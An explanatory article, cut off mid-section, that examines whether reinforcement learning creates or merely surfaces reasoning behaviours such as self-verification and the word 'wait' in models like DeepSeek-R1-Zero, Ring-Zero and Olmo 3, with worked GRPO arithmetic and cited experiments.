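# Does reinforcement learning create reasoning in language models, and does inference only reveal it?

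## How a reasoning model is trained and run

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. For a competition maths problem, it may write several pages of algebra in which it makes a mistake, notes that something does not fit, tries again and checks the result. DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 Think are examples whose weights anyone can download. Their developers all used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Researchers disagree about how much of the reasoning this training creates, and about what the written steps contribute when people use the trained model.

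### Producing text one token at a time

A language model is a neural network, a function whose output depends on its input and on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The input is text split into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks). The network computes a raw score for how well each token in a fixed vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, would fit next in the text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the remaining steps. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, a decoder selects one token, and that token is added to the text. The network then runs again on the longer text, so a solution of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 runs.

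The decoder can always take the most probable token, which is greedy decoding, or it can draw a token at random according to the probabilities, which is sampling. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how adventurous the draw is. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between only two tokens, with scores 2 and 1. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. At 0.5, they are 88% and 12%, and at 0.1 the model picks the higher-scoring token practically every time. According to *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), a temperature near zero amounts to greedy decoding, while a temperature of 1 leaves the model's learned distribution unchanged.

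Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so sampling a different token early on can lead to a very different solution. A single attempt is a noisy measure of what a model can do, so researchers often sample many solutions to each problem. Some report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is correct.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The weights start at arbitrary values, and the model reads text and predicts each next token. After each batch, the training program adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual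 text. Other models wrote much of this text.

Mid-training continues the same next-token prediction on selected data, and the weights keep changing. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with more code, mathematics and instruction-style text, and places it between the two in size. The size varies widely, from about 1.9 trillion tokens for the largest K2-Horizon model to 100 billion for the model family described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The Olmo team included thinking traces in that mix to prepare the model for later stages. A base model is one that has been through pretraining and any mid-training, and nothing else, so it may already have seen worked reasoning.

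In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. Each example pairs a request with a good response, and training adjusts the weights to make that response more probable given the request. For a reasoning model, many of the responses contain long written working. If another model wrote the responses, SFT is also a form of distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs.

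Reinforcement learning also changes the model's weights, but it uses different training material. Developers supply problems and a way to grade solutions, and the model writes the solutions without being shown worked examples at this stage.

The order of these stages varies. Ettinger and colleagues ran SFT first, then trained on pairs of better and worse responses, then used reinforcement learning. For its largest model, the K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five separate copies, each for its own domain, then merged their weights and finished with SFT to close the remaining gaps. DeepSeek-AI, the Chinese company behind DeepSeek-R1, also trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model with no SFT, which is called zero-RL. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 47 days for pretraining and mid-training and about 9 days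 for everything after.

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Even when the model solves a hard problem, inference does not change its weights and only adds text to its context.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe for post-training. The method is a loop:

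1. Take a problem for which a program can check the final answer.
2. Sample one or more solutions from the model as it currently stands.
3. Have the program extract the final answer from each solution and compare it with the known one.
4. Give a reward if the answer is correct, and none if it is not.
5. Adjust the weights so that rewarded solutions become more probable, and go back to the start with the adjusted model.

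The checking program can be very simple. For grade-school word problems, the Tülu team compared the last number in the response with the answer key and gave 10 points for a match and zero otherwise. Ettinger and colleagues used algebra software so that two ways of writing the same expression would count as equal, and for programming problems they ran the code against test cases.

The checker scores only the final answer. A solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning therefore gets full reward, and a sound argument gets none if a slip in its last line makes the answer wrong. DeepSeek-AI chose this design for R1-Zero because, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers suspected that reasoning patterns defined by people might limit what the model would explore. They rewarded only correct answers and a prescribed layout. Each training step used 32 questions with 16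 sampled solutions each, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions over 10,400 steps.

The sampling in step 2 is itself inference, because the model's weights stay fixed until the update that follows. Sampling also uses most of the computation. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that it took about five times as much computation as weight updates for their 32-billion-parameter model, and about fourteen times as much for their 7-billion-parameter model.

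Some versions of the method penalize the model for drifting from a reference model. The Tülu team subtracted a penalty from the reward that grew as the model's output probabilities moved away from those of the model it started from, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. DeepSeek-AI kept a small penalty of this kind for R1-Zero but replaced the reference model with the latest one every 400 steps, so the penalty limited drift from a recent version of the model rather than from the original. The Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon developers left the penalty out.

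### GRPO and the advantage formula

A reward of 1 means little by itself. If the model nearly always solves a problem, one more success is no news; if it nearly always fails, a success deserves a strong push. Reinforcement learning algorithms therefore compare each reward with an expected level, and the difference is called the advantage. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network of similar size to predict the expected level. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the second network. It samples a group of $G$ solutions to the same problem and takes the group's own average as the expected level:

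$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of solution $i$, $A_i$ is its advantage, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of 16 sampled solutions to a problem are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$, dividing by the number of samples as the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Each correct solution then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Apart from rounding, 4 × 1.73 equals 12 × 0.58, so the positive and negative advantages cancel.

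With a reward for the final answer, GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage. In a correct solution, the opening sentence, a useless detour, the word "wait", the recovery and the final number all get +1.73. In a wrong solution, nine good steps get the same −0.58 as the mistaken tenth step. The update then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage, in the context where they occurred, and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain from changing a token's probability. A single group doesn't identify which step mattered, but if checking a result helps, checks will appear more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones, and the difference adds up over many thousands of groups.

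A solution's length can also affect how much each of its tokens counts in training. The K2 Team averages over the tokens of each solution, so a solution of 20,000 tokens has the same total weight as one of 2,000, and each of its tokens has a tenth of the weight. Ettinger and colleagues average over all the tokens in the batch, so each token has the same weight however long its solution is.

When 1 of 16 solutions is correct, the formula gives it about +3.87 and each failure about −0.26. Ettinger and colleagues regard this amplification on very hard and very easy problems as a bias, so they don't divide by the standard deviation. With 4 correct solutions out of 16, their version gives each success +0.75 and each failure −0.25. When all 16 solutions are correct or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. The Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon developers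 both discard such groups. A problem that the model fails in every sample therefore contributes nothing to training until updates from other problems enable the model to solve it at least once.

This is also why developers sample at a fairly high temperature during training. Greedy decoding would return the same solution 16 times, each with the same reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon were all trained on samples generated at a temperature of 1.

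### The reasoning trace

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a model writes between the question and its final answer. A reasoning behaviour is a recognisable move in the trace, such as checking a result, backtracking or setting a subgoal. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that a model generates the tokens of the trace in the same way as those of the answer, and that the two differ in that training requires only the answer to present the solution to a reader.

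The model learns to produce marker tokens that separate its chain of thought from its answer on a user's screen. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a format in which each message opens with markers that name a channel, with "analysis" used for the chain of thought and "final" for the answer. Software outside the model detects these markers and sends the text after them to the right place. DeepSeek-AI used one pair of tags around the reasoning and another around the answer, explained this layout in the prompt, and rewarded R1-Zero for keeping to it.

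*What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) calls the destination of the reasoning tokens a "learned convention", which models may not always follow. Ronacher, a programmer, has seen older models with their thinking mode switched off write their reasoning into a command-line tool whose output was discarded. One program for running DeepSeek models switches thinking off by inserting the marker that closes the thinking section before the model has written anything, and the model then continues with its answer.

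The amount of reasoning can also be adjusted at inference. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow a line in its instructions that sets the reasoning level to low, medium or high, and higher levels produce longer traces on average. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, the larger gpt-oss model scored 50.4% at low, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high, using the same weights and no tools.

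### The claim in two halves

A common account of these models holds that reasoning behaviour emerges during reinforcement learning and that output at inference only reveals what training has already put into the weights. On the first claim, DeepSeek-AI wrote that self-verification (a model's checking of its own work within a trace) and reflection "appeared to emerge organically" during R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and OpenAI describes its reinforcement learning as teaching its models how to reason. *Position* (2025), a paper against treating traces as thoughts, comes close to the second claim when it describes post-training as "compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters".

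If base models already checked their work and backtracked before reinforcement learning, that would be evidence against the idea that reasoning emerges during that training. An experimenter can test whether inference only reveals reasoning by keeping a model's weights fixed and removing or altering the steps it has written. If the model then got questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, that would be evidence that inference does more than reveal reasoning.

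## Reasoning behaviour that appears when a base model is trained by reinforcement learning alone

The claim that reasoning emerges during reinforcement learning can be weak or strong. The weak claim is that a behaviour became frequent during a stage of training in which nobody demonstrated or directly rewarded it. The strong claim adds that the behaviour was absent before that stage. If a model checks its work in one solution out of a thousand before reinforcement learning and in most solutions afterwards, checking has emerged only in the weak sense.

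Zero-RL is a good setting for testing both senses of emergence, because no supervised fine-tuning comes between the base model and the reinforcement learning. To test for weak emergence, a researcher checks what the prompt and the reward specified and counts how often the behaviour appears during training. Testing for strong emergence also requires a count from the base model. No finite number of samples can prove that a behaviour was absent, and even very low rates matter. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero took about 5.3 million sampled solutions. A behaviour that the base model showed once in 40,000 solutions would appear about 130 times during that training even if its rate never rose, and each time it appeared in a correct solution, the update would make it a little more likely.

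### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-AI started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek-AI prescribed and rewarded a separate thinking section, so its appearance isn't emergence in either sense. Checking, backtracking and writing at length are different, because DeepSeek-AI didn't specify them in the prompt or the reward.

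*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, or from about 5 of the 30 problems to about 23. Taking a majority vote over several attempts raised the final score to 86.7%. On the hardest of five levels in MATH, a collection of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%. Memorised test problems probably don't explain much of this improvement. DeepSeek-AI removed pretraining texts that shared ten-word sequences with test questions. It concedes that paraphrases could have slipped through, but R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a 2024 Chinese olympiad that postdates the base model's training data.

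DeepSeek-AI tracked reflection by counting ten words that signal it, a list merged from three people's suggestions. The list includes "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", as well as "but" and "however", which are common in any prose. The count of these words rose five- to seven-fold during training. The word "wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

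DeepSeek-AI also published part of a trace from an intermediate version of the model, calling it an "aha moment". While solving an equation with nested square roots, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. In the published steps that follow, the model squares the same equation in the same way as before. This is good evidence that the model had begun to interrupt itself and restart, but it doesn't show a restart correcting an error.

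On these figures, reflection emerged in R1-Zero in the weak sense. The timing of "wait" is harder to interpret because DeepSeek-AI doubled the limit on solution length at almost the same time, from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 at step 8,200. It reports that accuracy and length both jumped "as a result". Elsewhere in the paper, it attributes the growth in thinking time solely to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications", which can't be the whole explanation if doubling the limit made solutions longer.

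The limit could plausibly affect the use of "wait" too. A solution that reaches the limit before giving an answer earns no reward for correctness, so a low limit penalizes solutions that reconsider late and at length, and raising it removes that penalty. DeepSeek-AI reports no second run that kept the old limit, so the paper doesn't separate the effect of the limit from that of continued training. The higher limit can't fully explain the use of "wait", though, because the word was already appearing between steps 4,000 and 7,000.

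### What the base model wrote before reinforcement learning

None of this tests the strong sense, which depends on what DeepSeek-V3-Base did before reinforcement learning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave that model 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's prompt and found "a decent amount of self-reflections". In one response, the model wrote "Aha!" before introducing a trigonometric identity, which is a new idea rather than a correction. In another, on Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first *n* rows. So at least once, without reinforcement learning, the base model broke off, started over and produced a correct step.

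They counted reflection more strictly than DeepSeek-AI did. They left "wait" off their keyword list because it produced too many false positives, and kept phrases such as "double-check" and "re-evaluate". Even these phrases can produce false positives. One response used "check again" as a step in a search procedure, after increasing a number, and not to reconsider its reasoning. They therefore also had GPT-4o-mini judge each response, and combined the two methods. A question counted as showing reflection if at least one of eight responses did.

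This is compatible with DeepSeek-AI's statement that "wait" was *nearly* absent early in training. The word was rare, and training made it common. The claim in its strong sense therefore fails for reflective words and simple acts of reconsideration. It remains open for the long sequences of attempts and corrections that R1-Zero later produced, because Liu and colleagues recorded only whether a response contained any reflection, not how much the reflection contributed to the answer.

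Their length measurements also change how to interpret the five- to seven-fold rise. The table gives the average length, in characters, of responses to the same questions.

| Type of response | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 |
| Not in the required format | 881 | 7,870 | 8.9 |

If responses became about eight times longer while the count of reflective words rose five- to seven-fold, those words did not become a larger share of the text, and their share may have fallen slightly. Most of the rise could therefore come from the model writing more. The comparison is rough, because the two teams used different samples and DeepSeek-AI describes its measure both as a count and as a frequency.

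Liu and colleagues then tested whether responses with reflection were more accurate than those without. They took the questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts and sampled 100 responses to each. For nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. This comparison may understate the benefit of reflection, because a model may reflect mainly when its solution is already going wrong. Reflection could then correct some of those solutions without making reflective responses more accurate on average than the others. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that reflection may have helped the model explore during training, which their comparison doesn't measure.

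How much reinforcement learning appears to add also depends on the base model's prompt. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model from Alibaba, on five mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 33.1% when given only the question and 7.9% with R1-Zero's prompt. After reinforcement learning, it reached roughly 40% with either, if the training questions were varied enough. The gain is about 32 points with R1-Zero's prompt and about 7 with the question alone. Much of the larger gain is recovery from a prompt that suited the model badly. This objection doesn't directly apply to R1-Zero, because its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, answered questions more reliably with that prompt than without it.

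DeepSeek-AI names a likely source of the base model's habits. It says it pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not intentionally include synthetic data, but some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the model may have learned indirectly. It adds that the mathematical and programming text exposed the model to "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". It says this exposure let the base model generate plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning then identified and improved the good ones. This account is much closer to weak emergence than to strong, although the same paper describes self-verification as emerging organically.

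Few reports of "aha moments" include a count from the base model. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning alone to Qwen2-VL-2B, a base model that takes images as well as text. Accuracy on a test of spatial reasoning rose from 31.4% to 59.5%, compared with 57.8% after supervised fine-tuning on the same data. Their evidence for the aha moment is a single passage in which the model writes "But wait! I can think of something else", and they don't report how often the base model wrote such things. On questions about depth, such as which of two objects is nearer, the base model scored 0.16%, although guessing between two options would give about 50%. This suggests that the base model mostly failed to give an answer in a usable form. Zhou and colleagues mention that it tended to write HTML code early in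 training, until reinforcement learning suppressed this. Part of the 28-point gain therefore probably came from the model learning to give a usable answer.

### Whether the training formula makes answers longer

Longer traces are often taken as a sign that a model has learned to reflect. Liu and colleagues proposed a duller explanation for part of the growth, which lies in how GRPO weights tokens. In the original version, from *DeepSeekMath*, the update averages over the tokens of each solution before averaging over the group. Leaving out the clipping rule and the penalty for drift, the update follows

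$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{A_i}{n_i}\sum_{t}\nabla\log p_{i,t}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tokens in solution $i$, $A_i$ is its advantage, $p_{i,t}$ is the probability of its token $t$, and the last term is the direction in which the weights must move to make that token more probable. Each token therefore gets a push of $A_i/n_i$, apart from the common factor $1/G$. In the earlier example, where 4 of 16 solutions were correct, correct solutions had an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. The pushes, multiplied by 1,000 to make them readable, are:

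| | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | +1.73 | +0.43 |
| Wrong solution | −0.58 | −0.14 |

Training reinforces short correct solutions more strongly than long ones. It penalizes each token of a long wrong solution only a quarter as much as each token of a short one, so the model's wrong answers should grow longer over many updates.

To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with ordinary GRPO and with a version they call Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation of the rewards. Responses lengthened in both runs while the reward was rising. After the reward levelled off, responses kept growing under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test benchmarks substantially shorter and maintained reasoning performance. The formula therefore seems to explain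 the late, unproductive growth but not the early growth. Because the experiment removed both divisions at once, the difference between the runs may not be due entirely to the division by length.

It is doubtful that any of this happened to R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* prints an objective that does not divide by length. It multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the whole solution's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. The logarithm of a solution's probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so at the start of an update every token gets the full advantage, however long the solution is. In the example above, each token in both wrong solutions would get −0.58. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) prints the same form of the objective. Liu and colleagues' argument applies to the formula in *DeepSeekMath*, which *DeepSeek-R1* cites as its source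 for GRPO, but not to the one it prints for R1-Zero.

Training code may divide by length even when the published formula doesn't. Liu and colleagues examined five public code bases for Proximal Policy Optimization, whose formula also has no division by length, and found that all five divided by it. But their table of response lengths gives some evidence on R1-Zero. The bias should make wrong answers grow more than correct ones. Wrong answers were 1.67 times as long as correct ones in the base model and 1.65 times as long in R1-Zero. Correct answers became eight times longer, which a bias towards brevity in correct answers wouldn't produce. The comparison is imperfect because the averages leave out solutions that hit the length limit, and the questions that R1-Zero still gets wrong are probably harder than those the base model got wrong. Still, it counts somewhat against the length bias as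 the main cause of R1-Zero's long traces.

The algorithm may affect response length in another way. Proximal Policy Optimization usually subtracts a drift penalty from the reward at every token, so longer responses accumulate a larger penalty. GRPO puts the penalty in the objective instead, which DeepSeek-AI suggests lets responses grow longer more freely.

Common practice has also changed since Liu and colleagues wrote their paper. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning libraries now weight every token in a group equally, regardless of the length of the solution it belongs to.

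### Ring-Zero

The largest published test of zero-RL used a base model with a trillion parameters. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, a project of Renmin University of China and the technology company Ant Group, started from Ling-2.5-1T-Base, which uses 63 billion of its parameters for any one token. They also trained a 104-billion-parameter model and ran their detailed comparisons on that one. The training had four stages:

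1. Reinforcement learning on the base model, with a reward for correctness and format. The length limit rose from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, doubling every 800 steps. The model then scored 84.2% on AIME 2026.
2. Self-distillation. The trained model solved problems several times, and the developers kept the shortest correct trace, had the model cut redundant passages, and fine-tuned the original base model on the results. The score rose to 88.1%.
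3. More reinforcement learning, now with a loss that averages within each solution. The score rose to 92.5%.
4. Reinforcement learning with low, medium and high length budgets, each with its own instruction. With the highest budget, the model scored 91.4%.

Only the first stage is zero-RL in the strict sense. From the second stage on, the model had learned from worked examples, even though an earlier version of itself had written them. The developers had also removed repetitive verification steps from those examples, so later traces partly reflect their choice of how much checking to keep.

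Base models tend to give short responses, and in the first stage Tang and colleagues wanted to "explicitly encourage longer generation". They therefore summed the loss over all tokens without dividing by the length of the solution, so a correct solution of 4,000 tokens contributes four times as many token updates as one of 1,000. On the 104-billion-parameter model, this loss made traces much longer, while averaging the loss within each solution kept their length flat.

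Liu and colleagues found the opposite, that dropping the division by length held back growth in length. The two experiments differ in model size, update rule and whether the standard deviation was also removed, and neither team tested the other's conditions. The teams also disagree about what counts as a bias. According to Liu and colleagues' mathematics, a plain sum does not itself favour length, and solutions lengthen only if longer ones are more often correct. Tang and colleagues regard the same sum as favouring length, because longer solutions produce larger updates. Both experiments show that the choice of loss can change the length of traces considerably, so length alone is poor evidence that a model has learned to reflect.

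Other results from the same project strengthen that conclusion. Tang and colleagues found that the model's answers kept getting longer during training even on easy questions that it already answered correctly at the first attempt. Doubling the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response length but barely raised the reward. This is the closest available substitute for the run that DeepSeek-AI didn't report. It suggests that a higher limit can lengthen traces without much benefit, although R1-Zero's accuracy did jump when its limit rose. In another run, a loosely specified format let the model add endless garbled text after its answer, which made responses much longer without raising the reward. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded length directly in an instruction-tuned version of their vision model, its responses grew longer but its accuracy stayed about the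 same.

Tang and colleagues list five behaviours that they say the trillion-parameter model developed spontaneously:

- Human-sounding remarks, such as "brain fart" on noticing an error or "nailed it" after a success.
- Numbered steps and headings.
- Self-verification.
- Trying several methods within one trace, which they call parallel reasoning.
- Breaking off a long derivation to guess, which they call "context anxiety" and attribute to the approaching length limit.

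Their example of self-verification is convincing. The model calculates the volume of liquid in a partly filled horizontal tank using both a standard formula and an integral, and gets the same correct answer each time.

For each behaviour, however, the evidence consists of example traces. Tang and colleagues give no counts over the course of training, and they did not measure any of the five behaviours in Ling-2.5-1T-Base. They state that the base model rarely writes step-by-step derivations because it gives reasoning tokens very low probabilities, which means that it sometimes does write them. They trace the human-sounding remarks to internet forums in the pretraining data, so by their own account the model inherited that habit. The smaller model also weakens the case for spontaneous checking, because they had to add a hand-designed reward to get structured formatting and self-verification.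 Those behaviours therefore didn't emerge in that model even in the weak sense. The trillion-parameter model needed no such reward, which is some evidence that weak emergence depends on scale, but not much, because it comes from only two models.

Researchers distinguish sharpening, which makes solutions a model could already produce more likely, from discovery, which lets it reach solutions that the starting model practically never produced. To measure how the range of solvable problems changed during the first stage of training, Tang and colleagues tracked pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single attempt, and pass@1024, the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. Pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They conclude that reinforcement learning first discovers new reasoning patterns and then sharpens them.

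The second half of that conclusion follows from the data more directly than the first. If the model solves no more problems in 1,024 attempts but solves more of them on the first attempt, it has become more reliable within roughly the same range. An early rise in pass@1024 doesn't require discovery, however. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts. Its chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts is

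$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{5000}\right)^{1024}\approx 19\%$$

If training raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500, the chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts rises to 87%. Pass@1024 therefore increases sharply, even though training only made a solution the model already had more likely. The first-stage method was well suited to producing this effect because Tang and colleagues chose an update rule that amplifies low-probability tokens. The length limit also doubled every 800 steps, which may have brought some problems within reach by leaving room for longer solutions.

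The Ring-Zero paper's description of the early phase fits this reading. It describes the phase as unlocking patterns that were "dormant during pretraining", and calls the knowledge acquired in pretraining a "rigid upper bound" on what zero-RL can reach. There is a wider dispute about how far a rise in pass@k at large *k* can count as new ability. For Ring-Zero, the most direct check would be to take the problems first solved within 1,024 samples during the early phase and sample the base model, before any RL, many thousands more times on them, with the final length limit.

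## Self-verification as a word, an act and a cause of better answers

Researchers often count three different things as self-verification. A model may write a revision marker, a word such as "wait" that often comes just before it reconsiders something. It may check a step, and it may reach a better answer because of a check.

One late version of Olmo 3 writes "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which uses the word "wait" but only restates a value that was already correct. A model can check its work without using the word or changing its answer, for example by putting its solution x = 3 back into the equation and finding that it holds. A model that fails a problem on one attempt may also solve it on the next by chance in sampling, without the word or a check. If accuracy and the use of "wait" rise together during training, that alone doesn't show that checking caused the improvement.

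### Where "wait" comes from

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of 120 models. They sampled solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and counted how often the word appeared, in any spelling, per 1,000 tokens. They treated the word as nearly absent when the rate was below 0.05.

The main result comes from 18 zero-RL runs that started from base models that didn't use the word "wait". The nine base models came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families and had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of the 18 runs. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and it wrote the word 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other reflective phrases didn't replace it. In one run, "hmm", "hold on" and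 "let me check" made up 0.0% of reflective sentence openings, and nearly all the openings were "however".

The median gain probably overstates how much the models learned, because each run used its own prompt and some prompts suited the base model badly. Three of the runs trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 16.9%, 35.8% and 43.0% and finished between 75% and 80% each time. But even the smallest of these gains is about 33 points, so a model can improve a great deal without writing "wait".

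Models usually learn to write "wait" from their training data. Developers fine-tuned 14 models on reasoning traces, starting from base models that did not use the word, and 13 of them began writing it at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens. The other, a model from NVIDIA, opened its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. Olmo 3's developers released checkpoints from every stage of training, so the table can follow the 7-billion-parameter model from pretraining to its zero-RL version.

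| Olmo 3 7B after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| Mid-training | 4.0 | 35.7% |
| Final base model | 5.1 | 52.3% |
| Zero-RL | 12.7 | 84.9% |

The word first appeared during mid-training, when the developers included thinking traces. Human annotators examined 27 occurrences from the mid-training checkpoint and judged only 15 to be reflective.

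Reinforcement learning then made "wait" more frequent, to a peak of 17.0 per 1,000 tokens, before its rate fell again. The share of occurrences written "Wait," with a capital and a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, and the sentences it opened shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1. Reinforcement learning doesn't always make the word more frequent. When Kou and colleagues trained the same base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, without a penalty for drift, "wait" fell to 0.81 times its starting rate. In the released run, it had risen to 1.58 times its starting rate by the same step.

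They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait,", after which the model wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model did not write it once in about 3 million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. They had predicted that reinforcement learning would make the word more frequent.

Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had reached the length limit and earned no reward, so training might have removed "wait" by favouring short responses. Kou and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens instead of 3,072. Among responses that finished, the word's rate again fell from 7.45 to below 0.01. They conclude that training penalised the marker itself. Their comparison run makes this less certain, because when they planted the neutral opener "Next,", its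 rate also fell, to 12% of the original. Perhaps the planted "wait" rarely led to useful checks, so keeping it did not increase the reward.

General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, is the one exception among the 18 runs. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, while the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to open self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in the base model, because Alibaba reports a pretraining stage with extra reasoning and synthetic data. They don't know whether that data included reasoning traces.

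They describe their evidence on origins as observational, since the models they compare differ in training data and recipe as well as in their use of the word. Each released series of checkpoints comes from a single training run, and all the reinforcement learning runs used mathematics in English and models of at most 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is about twenty times that size, but its history fits the pattern of Olmo 3 because its base model already wrote "wait" occasionally.

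### Two different counts from the same base model

Another experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base seems to contradict the main finding. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO directly to the model and counted about 5.7 uses of "wait" per response, up from 0.3 before training. When Kou and colleagues ran GRPO on the same base model, the final rate was 0.03 per 1,000 tokens.

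Part of the difference is a matter of units. Responses in Zhang and colleagues' experiment averaged 6,504 tokens after training and 3,248 before, so the rates per 1,000 tokens are

$$\frac{5.7}{6.504}\approx 0.88 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.3}{3.248}\approx 0.09$$

The trained model's rate is still about 30 times the rate Kou and colleagues found in theirs. But the base model's rate of 0.09 is above their threshold of 0.05. Under Zhang and colleagues' conditions, Qwen3-4B-Base already used the word before reinforcement learning, which then multiplied its use.

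The prompt may explain why the same weights gave different counts. Zhang and colleagues ended their prompt with a tag that opens a thinking section, which could lead a base model to imitate reasoning traces if it saw any in pretraining. They also trained on different problems, tested on the harder AIME and sampled at a temperature of 0.6. Temperature can have a large effect. At 0.6, the zero-RL version of Olmo 3 wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, about six times its rate at 1.0, and 29% of its responses reached the length limit. Neither team varied these conditions one at a time on Qwen3-4B-Base. A simple first test would be to count "wait" in the base model's responses with and without the thinking tag.

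For now, the result from the 18 runs is best taken as a claim about base models that did not write "wait" under the particular prompts used. It still counts against the idea that reinforcement learning routinely invents "wait", because in both experiments where the word appeared after training, the base model had written it at least once.

### Whether the word tracks errors

Counting how often a model writes "wait" doesn't show whether it is checking anything, so Kou and colleagues tested for checking by planting errors. For each problem, they prepared a partial solution with only correct steps and a copy with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue both versions and recorded whether a revision marker, such as "wait", appeared within two sentences. A marker after the error counted as a hit, and a marker after correct steps counted as a false alarm.

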